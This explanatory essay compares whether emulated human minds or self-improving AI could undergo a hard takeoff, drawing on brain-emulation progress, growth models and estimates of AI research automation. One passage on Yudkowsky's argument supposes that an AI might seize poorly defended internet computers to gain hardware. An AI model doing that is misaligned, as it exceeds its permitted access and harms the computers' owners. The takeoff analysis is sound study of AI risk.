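# Would an emulated human mind undergo a hard takeoff? A comparison with self-improving AI

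## What an emulated mind is, and what a hard takeoff would mean for one

Whole brain emulation is a proposal to copy a particular person's brain into software closely enough that the running program, called an emulation, would think and act as that person would. Nobody has built an emulation, but economists, philosophers and AI researchers have argued about what would happen if somebody did, including how fast emulated minds could go from human ability to something far beyond it. Some researchers expect AI systems to make that jump in days or months once they can design their own successors. An emulation would also be a mind in software, which its owner could copy, pause, speed up or edit, and this raises the question of whether it would make the same jump.

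### From a brain to a program

In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) call a model a simulation if it matches a brain's outputs by whatever means, and an emulation only if it does so through the same internal causal steps, at some chosen level of biological detail. In their example, a language model trained on a person's diary would write convincingly in the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely invent one. An emulation would recall the memory or report that it had none.

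Building an emulation takes a scan, a model of how neurons work, and a computer to run the two together. The scan destroys the brain. Technicians preserve the dead tissue chemically, cut it into sections a few tens of nanometres thick, and image each one, usually with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from section to section, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a wiring diagram of which neurons connect to which, and through how many synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes a signal to the next.

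A connectome lacks, among other things, the exact strength and delay of each synapse and the electrical properties of each neuron, as the neuroscientist Mineault notes in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026). Modellers have to supply these by writing equations for how a neuron turns its inputs into output, then adjusting the parameters until the model neurons fire the way neurons do in recordings from living animals. Schons, project lead of the *State of Brain Emulation* survey, writes in the essay *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) that this fitting is the central difficulty, more than computing power. Even one simple model neuron with a few synapses has hundreds of parameters, and most of the recordings needed to set them do not exist. Once the model runs, its builders connect it to a simulated body, which supplies sights and sounds and carries out movements.

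### Fixed and learning emulations

The equations have to cover both how a neuron responds to its inputs over milliseconds and how the network changes with use. Synapses strengthen and weaken over minutes and hours, and the brain grows some connections and prunes others over days and weeks. Neuroscientists call these changes plasticity, and most of what a person learns depends on them.

An emulation that captured only the fast part would have fixed synapses. For a short while it might talk and reason much as the original person did, because a thought in progress consists largely of neural activity and needs no new wiring, but it would retain nothing new. The nearest human case is severe amnesia, in which a patient can follow a conversation but remembers none of it ten minutes later. A fixed emulation would be even more impaired, since amnesic patients can often still learn new motor skills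 and it could not.

An emulation whose synapses stayed fixed after the scan could not do research in any useful sense. Over months, a researcher notices which experiments don't fit the results she has read, and she develops a feel for the problem that she could not have written down. A fixed emulation would start each day with only the knowledge it had when it was scanned. It could keep notes, but it would have to reread them each time, and human working memory holds only a handful of items at once. Present-day language models get a good deal done with fixed parameters, but they can draw directly on a very long text at every step, and a brain has nothing comparable apart from its synapses. Arguments about a takeoff therefore have to assume emulations that learn.

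That assumption is demanding. A scan captures a single instant and destroys the tissue, so nobody can compare the same brain at that resolution before and after it learns something. Zanichelli and colleagues rate brain models on their plasticity, from a completely static network to one that grows and prunes its own connections, and separately on how long their learning lasts, from seconds to years. According to Schons, any viable emulation must include activity-driven changes in wiring, along with the wiring diagram itself, accurate neural activity, and certain non-neuronal cells and hormone-like signals. No existing model of any animal has all of these.

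### Where the work stands

The smallest nervous system that the field studies closely belongs to the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. Scientists published its first connectome in 1986. Simulations that link the worm's neurons to a model of its body now reproduce some basic behaviours, but little more. Critics often cite the lack of a working worm emulation as a reason to doubt that brain emulation is feasible. Schons replies that worms are hard to record from, because they twist too fast for current tracking software and the best recordings cover about half their neurons, for a few minutes, with the worm immobilised. That seems a fair reply about recording, but it also means that the field has yet to validate the method on any animal.

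Emulation has gone better with fruit flies. In 2024 a group at UC Berkeley turned a connectome of about 140,000 fly neurons into a simulation with very little tuning. According to Mineault, every neuron got the same parameters, and the strength of each connection was its synapse count times one constant, which the group found by trial and error. When they activated the sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread through the network in patterns that matched real flies reasonably well, and the model reproduced one feeding behaviour and one grooming behaviour. Most of the virtual brain stayed inactive throughout, and the model did not reproduce flight, social behaviour or learning.

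The Berkeley result suggests that wiring may explain much of how a fly's brain works, but it is weaker evidence about people. Fly brains are much alike from one animal to the next, as Mineault points out, and wiring determines their function more than it does in the mammalian cortex, where much depends on learning.

Two announcements in 2026 sounded like bigger advances than they were. In March the start-up Eon Systems claimed the first complete fly emulation in a virtual body and said a mouse would follow within two years. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, Eon's published brain model drew on the Berkeley group's work, and Eon had not released the new part, the link between brain and body. In September Google and the Janelia Research Campus, a US biology institute, released a fuller map of a male fly. According to Leong (2026), in *Google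 Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain*, the map has over 166,000 neurons and roughly 125 million connections. It also includes the nerve cord that carries commands to the body, so a modeller can now connect the brain to a virtual body through the fly's own wiring.

Within days programmers had the map "playing" Doom, Super Mario 64 and the rhythm game Beat Saber. Leong sees these demonstrations as a sign that the map is useful in practice. According to ilSoftware.it's *La mappa del cervello di una mosca ora fa girare DOOM*, however, the developer of the Doom version decided which cells would count as which game command. Mineault, who writes that "we have not uploaded flies," read the demonstrations' source code where he could find it and concluded that most of them never run a full loop from the senses to movement. The Beat Saber programmer said that his fly had overtrained on a single track and made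 little use of what it saw.

No complete connectome of a mouse brain exists. The largest piece anyone has densely reconstructed is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, which has some 120,000 neurons and is about 0.2% of the brain's volume. A US National Institutes of Health programme aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a whole one by 2033.

Much larger simulations have been run, but without scans of the wiring between individual neurons. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It's Wildly Realistic* describes a model of the mouse cortex with nearly ten million neurons, built from databases of cell types and connections between regions and run on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on 14,000 graphics processors.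 The run covered about five minutes of brain time at 1/120 of natural speed, so it took some ten hours. The team extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's head, at a resolution far too coarse to show a single cell, and gave each neuron a fifth to a tenth of the synapses it should have. The work was informative about computers, but it did not reproduce anyone's mind.

Schons estimates that emulating a sub-million-neuron brain, such as a fly's or a larval fish's, will take three to eight years. If that succeeds, he guesses that a convincing mouse model could follow in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, and a first human model by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic and attaches very wide error bars. Costs could easily be ten times higher, and the mouse model could take ten years longer and the human model 20 to 50 years longer. He doubts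 that AI will shorten the schedule as much as readers might expect, because so many of the steps involve handling tissue, and chemistry limits how fast that can be done. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also puts human emulation "a few decades away", but this is hardly an independent estimate, because one of the institute's scientists helped to write the 2025 survey.

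Schons also expects the first human models to be generic, pieced together from data on many brains, without any one person's memories or personality. But the takeoff arguments nearly always start from a copy of a particular person, usually a very capable engineer or scientist whose skills the scan preserves. On Schons's account, such a copy would arrive later than the late 2040s, if at all.

### What could take off

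The expectation of a sudden rise in machine ability goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better one than people could, and that one could design a better one still. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human ability far behind. This process, in which each system designs a successor that is better at designing the next, is now called recursive self-improvement. Good did not show that each improvement would raise ability enough to make the next one possible, and much of the later dispute is about whether it would.

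Most people who make the hard takeoff argument today have artificial general intelligence (AGI) in mind, meaning an AI system that isn't copied from a brain and can do nearly all intellectual work at human level or above. A hard takeoff is a rise from about human level to far above it in days to months, too fast for outsiders to respond. Such a rise counts as a hard takeoff whatever its cause. Recursive self-improvement is one possible cause, and there may be others.

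An emulation would not start where Good's machine does. On its first day it is as able as the person whose brain went under the microscope, and no abler. A copy of a good engineer is no better at designing minds than the engineer was, so something has to grow before Good's reasoning can get a grip. There are four candidates:

- The quality of a single mind, or what it can understand and invent given enough time. Large gains here probably require changes to its architecture, the basic design by which it learns and reasons, as opposed to what it has learned.
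- Its speed. The usual measure is the speed-up factor, the subjective time an emulation lives through divided by the time on the clock.
- The number of minds. Copying a file is cheap, though every running copy needs hardware of its own.
- The economy those minds run, with its factories, power stations and laboratories.

Suppose a company emulates one chip designer and runs her at 100 times human speed. In a calendar week she does a hundred weeks of work, almost two years' worth. Her speed has jumped overnight, but the quality of her mind has not changed, and a theory she could never have understood is still beyond her. There is still only one of her, so the economy has gained a single very fast worker, and the factory that makes her chips takes as long as it did before.

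Emulations could therefore run very fast without becoming cleverer, and a million of them might outpace everyone else even if they could not redesign themselves. Gains in speed, numbers and intelligence can also reinforce one another. For example, a sped-up designer may find ways to make emulation cheaper, which would make it possible to run more designers. Such feedback loops could exist without being strong enough to cause a hard takeoff.

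The question took its present form in a late-2008 blog debate, which Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. "Foom" was their word for an AI rapidly improving its own capabilities. Robin Hanson, an economist, brought in emulations because they were the AI scenario he understood best, and those who replied to him were partly thinking about different quantities. Hanson expected emulations to push the whole economy into a faster mode of growth, with the leading project seldom much more than a year ahead of its rivals. Carl Shulman, a guest contributor, thought the first project to succeed could turn a few loyal experts into millions of fast copies, set them to work on improving emulation, and gain a growing lead over the rest of the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, put emulations in "the modified-human family", which he thought too hard to redesign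 without superhuman intelligence, and expected explosive self-improvement to come from AI systems that can rewrite themselves.

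## How AI systems could improve their successors, and how strong that loop is

Yudkowsky pictured an AI system that improves itself by rewriting its own program. AI companies now run a less direct loop, in which AI systems help people build the next ones. Economists have started to measure how strong this loop is. Nobody can do the same for emulations, so AI is the obvious case to compare them with.

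### One round of the loop

A modern AI model is a neural network, which turns an input into an output using a very large set of numbers called weights. Researchers choose the network's design, the data, and the training procedure, a program that sets the weights by adjusting them little by little until the model performs well. They test changes on small models, combine the changes that seem to help, and then do one very large training run. Such a run can take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Further training then improves particular skills, such as programming.

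The loop closes when the company uses the new model to develop the next one. The model writes code for experiments, runs them, analyses the results and suggests what to try next. If it does this better than the last model did, the next round should finish sooner or bring a larger improvement. As a small example, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) reports that AlphaEvolve, an AI agent built by Google DeepMind, found changes to algorithms that cut the training time of language models by 1%.

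An AI system working on its successor uses much the same method as its human colleagues. It proposes a change to the training procedure, tries it, and checks whether the resulting model is better. It doesn't work out what its own weights do and write in better ones, because a model has billions of unlabelled weights, and neither engineers nor models can yet read them well enough. In this respect, a trained network is more like a brain than like an ordinary program.

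In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky imagined a more direct kind of improvement, in which an AI would write a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories than the one it used itself. If it succeeded, it could switch to the new algorithm at once and think better from then on. A present-day model might well come up with a better memory algorithm, but somebody would have to train a network that used it. Much of the disagreement about the speed of the loop is about how much computing power and time that training takes.

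Research on AI can also improve chips, but Chan and colleagues focus on software. A company can use a better model almost as soon as it exists, whereas a better chip has to wait for factories and construction, often for years. Better software also enlarges the research workforce without new hardware, because a company can run more copies of a more efficient model on the same chips. Chan and colleagues estimate that a leading company's existing hardware could run the equivalent of at least several million top human researchers, compared with the few thousand people such a company employs. The estimate assumes that AI systems reach expert level in AI research and cost no more to run than today's models.

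### A growth rule

Suppose that AI systems do all the research and that the hardware stock stays fixed. Let *e* stand for software efficiency, the amount of research work a given amount of hardware can do, and let *s* stand for cumulative research effort, all the work that anyone has put into improving the software so far. A simple rule links the two:

e is proportional to s^r

The exponent *r* is the returns parameter, the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative effort. Suppose a field has had a thousand researcher-years of work. If another thousand would double efficiency, *r* is 1. If they would quadruple it, *r* is 2, and if they would raise it by only 41%, *r* is 0.5.

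While people do the research, the number of researchers sets the rate at which *s* grows. Once AI systems do all of it, the effort they put in each month is proportional to *e*, so every gain in efficiency also speeds up the search for the next gain. Whether progress then accelerates depends on *r*, and the reasoning takes three steps:

1. To double *e*, the researchers have to multiply *s* by 2^(1/r). Each doubling of efficiency therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the doubling before it.
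2. At every stage of that new doubling, the workforce is twice as productive as it was at the same stage of the previous one.
3. Dividing the extra work by the extra productivity gives 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^((1−r)/r). Each doubling takes that many times as long as the last.

With *r* at 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing. With *r* at 1, every doubling takes the same time, and with *r* at 2, each takes about 0.71 times as long as the one before. The table assumes the first doubling takes 12 months. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient.

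| r | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | Ten doublings in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | over 1,000 years |
| 0.9 | 12 months | 13 months | 14 months | 14.5 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.1 | 12 months | 11.3 months | 10.6 months | 7.7 years |
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 3.3 years |

When *r* is above 1, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many of them fit into a finite period. At *r* = 2 that period is 41 months, after which the formula gives infinite efficiency. Real software has limits, so *r* would have to fall at some point before then, and nobody knows how far off that point is.

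The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the same contest more generally in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He wrote the rate at which a system's intelligence improves as optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the amount of skilled design effort going into the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. The growth rule is one version of this ratio, in which efficiency grows each month by a proportion equal to *r* times *e* divided by *s*. Here *e* is the optimization power, and recalcitrance rises with *s*, the total effort already spent. Progress speeds up if *e* outgrows *s*, which happens when *r* is above 1.

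The researchers in this rule need not be AI systems, so it would also fit emulated researchers working on emulation that needs less computing. The rule also doesn't measure the quality of the minds involved. A thousandfold gain in efficiency means the same machines can do a thousand times as much work of the same standard. Reaching minds far above human level requires a further assumption, which Whitfill and Wu state openly, that intelligence keeps rising without limit as the effective amount of computing used in training goes up. That assumption has some support for AI systems, because the software improvements that let a model run on less computing often also let a company train a better one on the hardware it already has.

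### Flatline or explosion

Yudkowsky argued from two historical processes to a stronger conclusion than the growth rule implies. In his account, natural selection put roughly constant pressure on brains and improved them at a steady or slightly accelerating pace. Human brains then produced knowledge at a roughly exponential pace, though the brains themselves hardly changed. In neither case did the product redesign what produced it. An AI that could improve its own thinking would do this, which he compared to reinvesting the interest on a bond each year instead of spending it.

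He argued that once the loop is closed, progress should either stall or accelerate rapidly. It stalls if each improvement leads to less than one further improvement of the same size, and accelerates if it leads to more. For an AI to improve at a pace people could comfortably follow, the returns would have to diminish at exactly the right rate, which he thought very unlikely. He gave examples of progress stalling. A compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, can make itself faster by translating its own code more efficiently, but only once. Eurisko, a program that revised its own rules for solving problems, improved some of them and then stalled.

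Yudkowsky expected a capable AI to go the other way, mainly because of how human intelligence had evolved. Human brains are only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, and building one doesn't take a thousand times as many genes as building a chimpanzee's. Evolution, which tries changes blindly, had apparently reached the human level without sharply diminishing returns, and he saw no reason why an intelligent designer should meet them at that point. He also thought that a sudden gain in hardware could tip a slowly improving AI into rapid growth, much as adding uranium to a pile can start a chain reaction. The AI might get that hardware by, for instance, taking over poorly defended computers on the internet.

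The growth rule partly supports Yudkowsky's argument. Doubling times stay constant only at exactly *r* = 1, and any other value eventually leads to a slowdown or a runaway. But either can take a long time to develop. A thousandfold gain takes roughly 14 years with *r* at 0.9 and 8 years with *r* at 1.1, which is neither a flatline nor a hard takeoff. At least over the first ten doublings, then, a considerably wider range of values produces a gradual rise than the single point his argument suggests.

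Yudkowsky didn't believe that equations like these could describe a self-improving AI. He expected too many sudden insights and bottlenecks, and made only qualitative predictions. But calling a gradual takeoff unlikely is still a claim about which rates of return are likely, and his evidence for it was indirect. The evolution of the brain shows that a blind search didn't stall before reaching the human level, but it doesn't show how quickly improvements to a neural network's training get harder to find.

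### Whether improvements get harder to find too quickly

The usual objection to an intelligence explosion is that improvements get harder to find. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) lists the AI researcher François Chollet among the critics who hold that diminishing returns, or more basic limits on self-improvement, would prevent one. The philosopher David Thorstad has also argued against an intelligence explosion, partly on the ground that good ideas become harder to find. The historical record supports this objection. Chan and colleagues note that keeping progress at the same rate in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development has taken more and more researchers.

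That record doesn't settle the matter, though, because an automated workforce would also grow. The question is which grows faster, the difficulty or the workforce. Economists usually study this with an equation from the economist Charles Jones, which Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, apply to software:

growth rate of e = θ × e^(−β) × I^λ

Here *I* is the current research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent β measures how much harder further improvement becomes as efficiency rises. The exponent λ measures how much it helps to have more researchers working at once, and it is below 1 if they duplicate work or have to wait for one another. The returns parameter *r* is λ/β. When λ = 1, the equation reduces to the growth rule.

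If AI systems do all the research, *I* grows in proportion to *e*, and the growth rate becomes proportional to e^(λ−β). Growth then speeds up if λ is larger than β, which means *r* is above 1. The history of hardware and agriculture shows that β is above zero, meaning that ideas get harder to find. To rule out an explosion on these grounds, a critic has to show that β is larger than λ in AI research.

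The simplest way to estimate *r* is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency doubles every year while effort doubles every two years, *r* is 2. Erdil and colleagues used more careful statistical methods on several kinds of software. For chess, they used Stockfish, a free engine that programmers updated frequently between 2013 and 2024, and measured how much less computing each new version needed to play equally well. They estimated *r* at about 0.83, which would mean a gradual slowdown. For the other kinds of software, they gave ranges with a 90% probability of containing the true value.

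| Field | 90% range for r |
|---|---|
| Computer vision | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers (programs that test logical formulas) | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming (finding the best allocation under constraints) | 0.25 to 3.10 |

Only the range for SAT solvers is entirely above 1, and SAT solving is only distantly related to AI research. The ranges for vision and reinforcement learning, the two fields closest to AI research, are compatible with anything from a slowdown to a rapid runaway.

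More data would narrow these ranges, but Erdil and colleagues point out that it would not settle what to count as research effort. For a chess engine, it could be the few people working on the leading engines, or everyone in the world who writes game-playing programs. The narrower group usually grows faster because it starts from almost nothing, and a faster-growing input gives a lower estimate of *r*. Researchers also had better computers each year, so an estimate that counts only people credits them with progress that came from the computers. Erdil and colleagues found that often no measure of effort predicted progress better than assuming that effort made no difference.

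Later estimates are somewhat higher. In 2025, Ho and Whitfill studied three subfields of AI research and, according to Chan and colleagues, obtained central values of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that if *r* stayed in that range after full automation, and nothing else held research back, AI progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half. They call the uncertainty substantial. Under the growth rule, a tenfold acceleration takes about ten months if *r* is 1.9 and efficiency initially grows tenfold a year, but about five years if *r* is 1.2 and efficiency initially triples each year.

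Both of those starting rates have been published. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of how fast the computing needed to train a model of a given ability has been falling. For the large initial training run alone, one group estimates that it has fallen by a factor of 3 a year, and another estimates about 2.5 for the largest models. For the whole process of building a model, the estimates are 3.5 and 10.

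The same survey gives figures for research inputs, which allow a rough check on *r*. Staff at the leading companies has grown two- to threefold a year, and the world's supply of AI chips about 3.3-fold. Researchers' salaries have made up about a third of the cost of developing models, so research inputs, weighted by cost, have roughly tripled each year. At that rate, a 2.5-fold yearly gain in efficiency implies an *r* of about 0.8, a threefold gain implies an *r* of 1, and a tenfold gain implies an *r* of about 2. Published estimates of the yearly efficiency gain therefore vary enough to place AI research on either side of the threshold.

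Another weakness of all these figures is that they mostly measure how efficiently a company can train a model, while the growth rule depends on how efficiently it can run one. Training and running efficiency have tended to improve together, but they may not improve at the same rate.

### Whether experiments would hold the loop back

The growth rule assumes that more researchers always means more research. But AI researchers spend much of their time waiting for experiments, and experiments need computing power. With the same hardware, a company that gained a million AI researchers could run only as many experiments as before. The new researchers might design those experiments better or learn more from each, but beyond some point extra researchers would have no computing power left to test their ideas.

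Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. When it is above 1, two inputs are substitutes, so plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. When it is below 1, they are complements, and the scarce input limits output. Whitfill and Wu find that if researchers and computing are substitutes, an explosion happens when *r* is above 1, as in the growth rule. If they are complements, total research effort is limited no matter how many AI researchers there are, and an explosion would require improvements to get easier to find as software gets better. In that case the existing human researchers could set one off on their own, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

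Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between computing and researchers from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. During those years the price of computing fell steeply compared with researchers' pay. In response, a company should buy much more computing per employee if it can easily replace researchers with computing, but hardly any more if it needs the two in fixed proportions. Whitfill and Wu gathered headcounts, salaries, chip rental prices and estimates of the computing each company used, then calculated how strongly computing per employee had followed relative prices across 27 company-years.

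The estimated elasticity of substitution was 2.58, which makes computing and researchers strong substitutes and leaves an explosion possible. Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption. Research may depend on how many experiments can be run at close to the size of the largest current models, and each such experiment needs more computing as those models grow. Under this assumption, the same companies and years gave an elasticity of −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would point to the opposite conclusion, because extra researchers would be useless without extra experiments.

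Neither estimate is robust. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for companies' research computing. According to a press report, OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year, so the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in their data. They acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio has shifted over time. The ratio is also in doubt, since Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development computing in 2024 on experiments and only 10% on final training runs. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the cost of computing differently, the first estimate dropped from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the line between substitutes and complements.

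Knowing how far researchers can rely on small experiments would settle the question. If a technique that works on a model a thousandth of the size reliably works on the full-sized one, researchers can run a very large number of useful tests on a fixed stock of hardware. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers already extrapolate from very small models in some cases, and that better research might extend this. But some ideas that help small models do nothing for large ones, and nobody has published data on how common this is.

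Chan and colleagues also consider other obstacles, including training time and data. If each generation needs a three-month training run, new generations can't arrive more than once every three months, however clever the researchers are. Companies can partly get around this by training existing models further or finding ways to train faster. As for data, the supply of text on the internet will probably grow too slowly to sustain even the present rate of progress beyond 2028. In mathematics and programming, models have increasingly learned from their own attempts, which a computer can check at once. Quick checks are also possible in research on AI training, where an AI agent can test whether a change makes training faster, but mostly not in biology.

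This suggests that the loop could speed up without making AI systems better at everything. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help to improve AI software, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. The narrow abilities could accelerate on their own. A company's models might become far better than people at making training cheaper while improving no faster than before at running a factory or a clinical trial. That would be an explosion in software efficiency without a hard takeoff in the full sense, since much of what the models could do would remain near the human level.

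A similar limit could apply within AI research. Suppose that training a model involves two kinds of computation, each half of the total, and that AI systems are good at making only one of them more efficient. Even if they eliminated that kind entirely, training would still need half as much computation as before. Cunningham and colleagues expect this unevenness to produce growth spurts, in which progress accelerates as AI systems work through the tasks they are good at, then slows when most of the remaining work is of other kinds. Several months of acceleration would therefore be weak evidence that it would continue for years.

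### How strong the loop was in 2026

AI companies report that AI systems already do a large share of their work. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI systems wrote over 80% of the code it approved in May 2026, up from a few per cent at the start of 2025. This is a large change in how programmers work, but it is a poor guide to the speed of research because writing code is only one of a researcher's tasks, and often not the slowest.

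Anthropic has also published a measure that comes closer to research, the share of its AI research and development work that its model Claude "leads", meaning that Claude completes it with only high-level human supervision. That share rose from about 1% early in 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and no outsider has repeated the measurement. Even if the figure is accurate, the work as a whole would go only about a third faster if the part Claude leads took people no time and the rest took as long as before.

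There are also notable individual results beyond the companies' figures. Chan and colleagues write that AI systems now complete research tasks that take human experts hours or days, whereas in 2023 they could manage only tasks that took seconds. An automated system has produced a paper, from idea to text, that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. But OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some of the company's research debugging problems that experienced people can solve, and systems with high benchmark scores don't always make people more productive.

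Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the loop's strength by how much more productive AI research becomes when models gain one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. They calculate that if each point raised productivity by at least 15%, progress would accelerate without any growth in staff or hardware. Based on engineers' reports of how much AI tools help them, they estimate that the gain has been about 9% per point since the arrival of coding agents, AI programs that can work through a programming task by themselves. They conclude that the feedback loops are getting stronger but are "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration.

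This verdict and estimates of *r* well above 1 can both be right, because the growth rule describes a company in which AI systems do all the work, so that doubling efficiency doubles the research workforce. In 2026, people still did much of the work, and a better model sped up only part of it. Cunningham and colleagues therefore multiply *r* by how much a gain in efficiency raises a model's abilities and by how much those abilities raise research output. The product has to exceed 1, and a gain of 9% where 15% is needed puts it at around 0.6.

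A loop with a strength of 0.6 still speeds up progress, but it can't keep progress accelerating unless other inputs grow too. In recent years they have, as companies have rapidly added staff and chips. We would expect even a weak loop to produce fast improvement when its inputs grow this quickly, so the fast improvement in AI up to 2026 doesn't prove that the loop sustains itself.

The 9% figure is less reliable than its precision suggests. Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation rough, and engineers may misjudge how much their tools help them. Companies don't publish how much computing they use to run AI researchers, as opposed to training models or testing ideas. The 15% threshold depends on estimates of efficiency growth, which vary widely. Chan and colleagues write that the newest systems are probably approaching the threshold, but they cite Cunningham and colleagues for this,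 so it should not count as a second measurement. Their group also includes staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, who know the internal work better than outsiders can but whose employers have an interest in how that work is perceived.

It is easier to tell that the loop is getting stronger than to tell how strong it is now. As AI systems take over more kinds of research work, each improvement speeds up a larger part of the process, and the loop's strength moves closer to *r*. Chan and colleagues report tentative extrapolations in which AI systems will be able to carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028. If *r* is above 1 and computing power doesn't limit progress, a loop that is too weak to sustain itself in 2026 could become self-sustaining within a few years.

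How soon that happens depends partly on whether AI systems can do the least routine parts of research, such as choosing a question and judging when an answer is good enough. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI agents may lack this "taste", in which case a shortage of human researchers could hold back the rest of the work. Chan and colleagues know of no data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks would slow progress. If people still have to make these judgements, doubling a model's efficiency doesn't increase the number of researchers who can make them, and the doubling times in the growth rule no longer apply.

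## Whether an emulated mind could redesign itself

AI systems improve their successors by changing a training procedure that people wrote and can revise. An emulation is not the product of such a procedure. Its design came from evolution and its contents from one person's life, and the engineers added only the equations needed to reproduce both. An emulated AI researcher might therefore be very good at improving neural networks and still have no idea how to improve her own mind.

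In a 2008 comment on one of Hanson's posts, included in their joint collection, Yudkowsky doubted that an emulated mind could redesign itself. He had first meant to reply that emulations are "nonrecursive", since "they're just people in silicon instead of carbon", and a world full of them would be more of the same, but faster. People don't rewrite their own brains, and moving a person onto a computer doesn't give her the knowledge to do it. If modifying a brain takes superhuman intelligence, as he believed, an emulation couldn't start, because it could get that intelligence only by modifying its brain.

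### The case against self-redesign

Yudkowsky gave few reasons in that comment, but the case for his view goes roughly as follows:

1. Engineers can copy a brain without understanding how it thinks. On the day the first emulation runs, nobody knows which features of the brain make a person clever, and the emulation doesn't know either.
2. Evolution did not build the brain for editing. It comes with no documentation and has few clean boundaries between its parts.
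3. The parts depend on one another. Each circuit grew up alongside the others and adjusted to their output, so a change that improves one circuit may upset several more.
4. An altered mind has to stay sane and go on learning, and it takes a long time to find out whether it does.
5. An emulation that doesn't understand itself can therefore only try changes more or less at random. Most will do harm and each takes a long time to test, so improvements arrive too slowly to start the process that Good described.

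The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) makes a related argument in *The Singularity*. He argues that to get from human-level AI to a system more intelligent than any human, people would need an "extendible method", one that they can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Machine learning probably qualifies, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or extend the learning process. Ordinary reproduction doesn't, because people can't have more intelligent children by getting better at conceiving them. Emulation isn't obviously extendible either. Better scans and equations would improve a crude emulation until it matched the original person, but greater accuracy after that wouldn't make it more intelligent.

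Chalmers's claim is narrower than Yudkowsky's because it concerns only the technique of copying a brain and leaves open whether anyone could edit the copy. He argues that emulation would not be enough on its own, but that people might modify emulated brains to make them more intelligent, or learn enough from them to find an extendible method.

The editing wouldn't have to achieve much at first. One critic objected that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers replied, in a follow-up article also called *The Singularity*, that a small extension is enough if it produces a system somewhat more intelligent than any person, because that system can then look for better methods itself. A project that had scanned one of the ablest people alive would start close to that level of intelligence.

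### Understanding a brain after copying it

In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, Loosemore (2011) argues that the one absolute requirement for an explosion is a system smart enough to understand its own design. He thinks a human-level AGI would meet this requirement almost by definition, because some people would understand its design and the AGI would have every intellectual ability that people have. This reasoning doesn't work for emulations, because people could copy a brain without understanding it. If the software proves too complex to improve, Loosemore relies on faster hardware instead, but that would give an emulation more time to think without changing how it thinks.

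Yudkowsky doubted that developers could get far without such understanding. Hanson had predicted that they would find ways to run emulations several orders of magnitude more cheaply, by taking shortcuts and checking that the emulated person stayed sane. Yudkowsky accepted that somebody might copy a bird without knowing how it works, but he thought it a much stronger claim that they could make the copy vastly more efficient while still not knowing. He conceded that any technology that could make emulations a thousand times more efficient without driving them insane "is powerful enough to upgrade the uploads".

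Whether the concession matters depends on where the efficiency comes from. Hanson answered that his predicted gains were relative to a first emulation that would probably include far more detail than it needed. Suppose the first emulation tracks thousands of chemical reactions in every synapse, and engineers discover that one equation per synapse produces the same behaviour. They could check this by comparing the emulated person's responses before and after the change. The emulation would then need far less computation, but the engineers would have learned almost nothing about how the person reasons.

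The first large reductions in the computing power needed for emulation would more likely come from leaving out unnecessary detail than from working out what a circuit computes and replacing it with a better algorithm. The Berkeley fly model gives this some support, because it used the same parameters for every neuron and still reproduced some real behaviour. Yudkowsky's concession would apply in full if the reductions came from better algorithms, since engineers who could replace circuits that way could probably also write an algorithm that does more. If the reductions came from leaving out detail, even a steep one would not mean that anyone was close to redesigning a mind.

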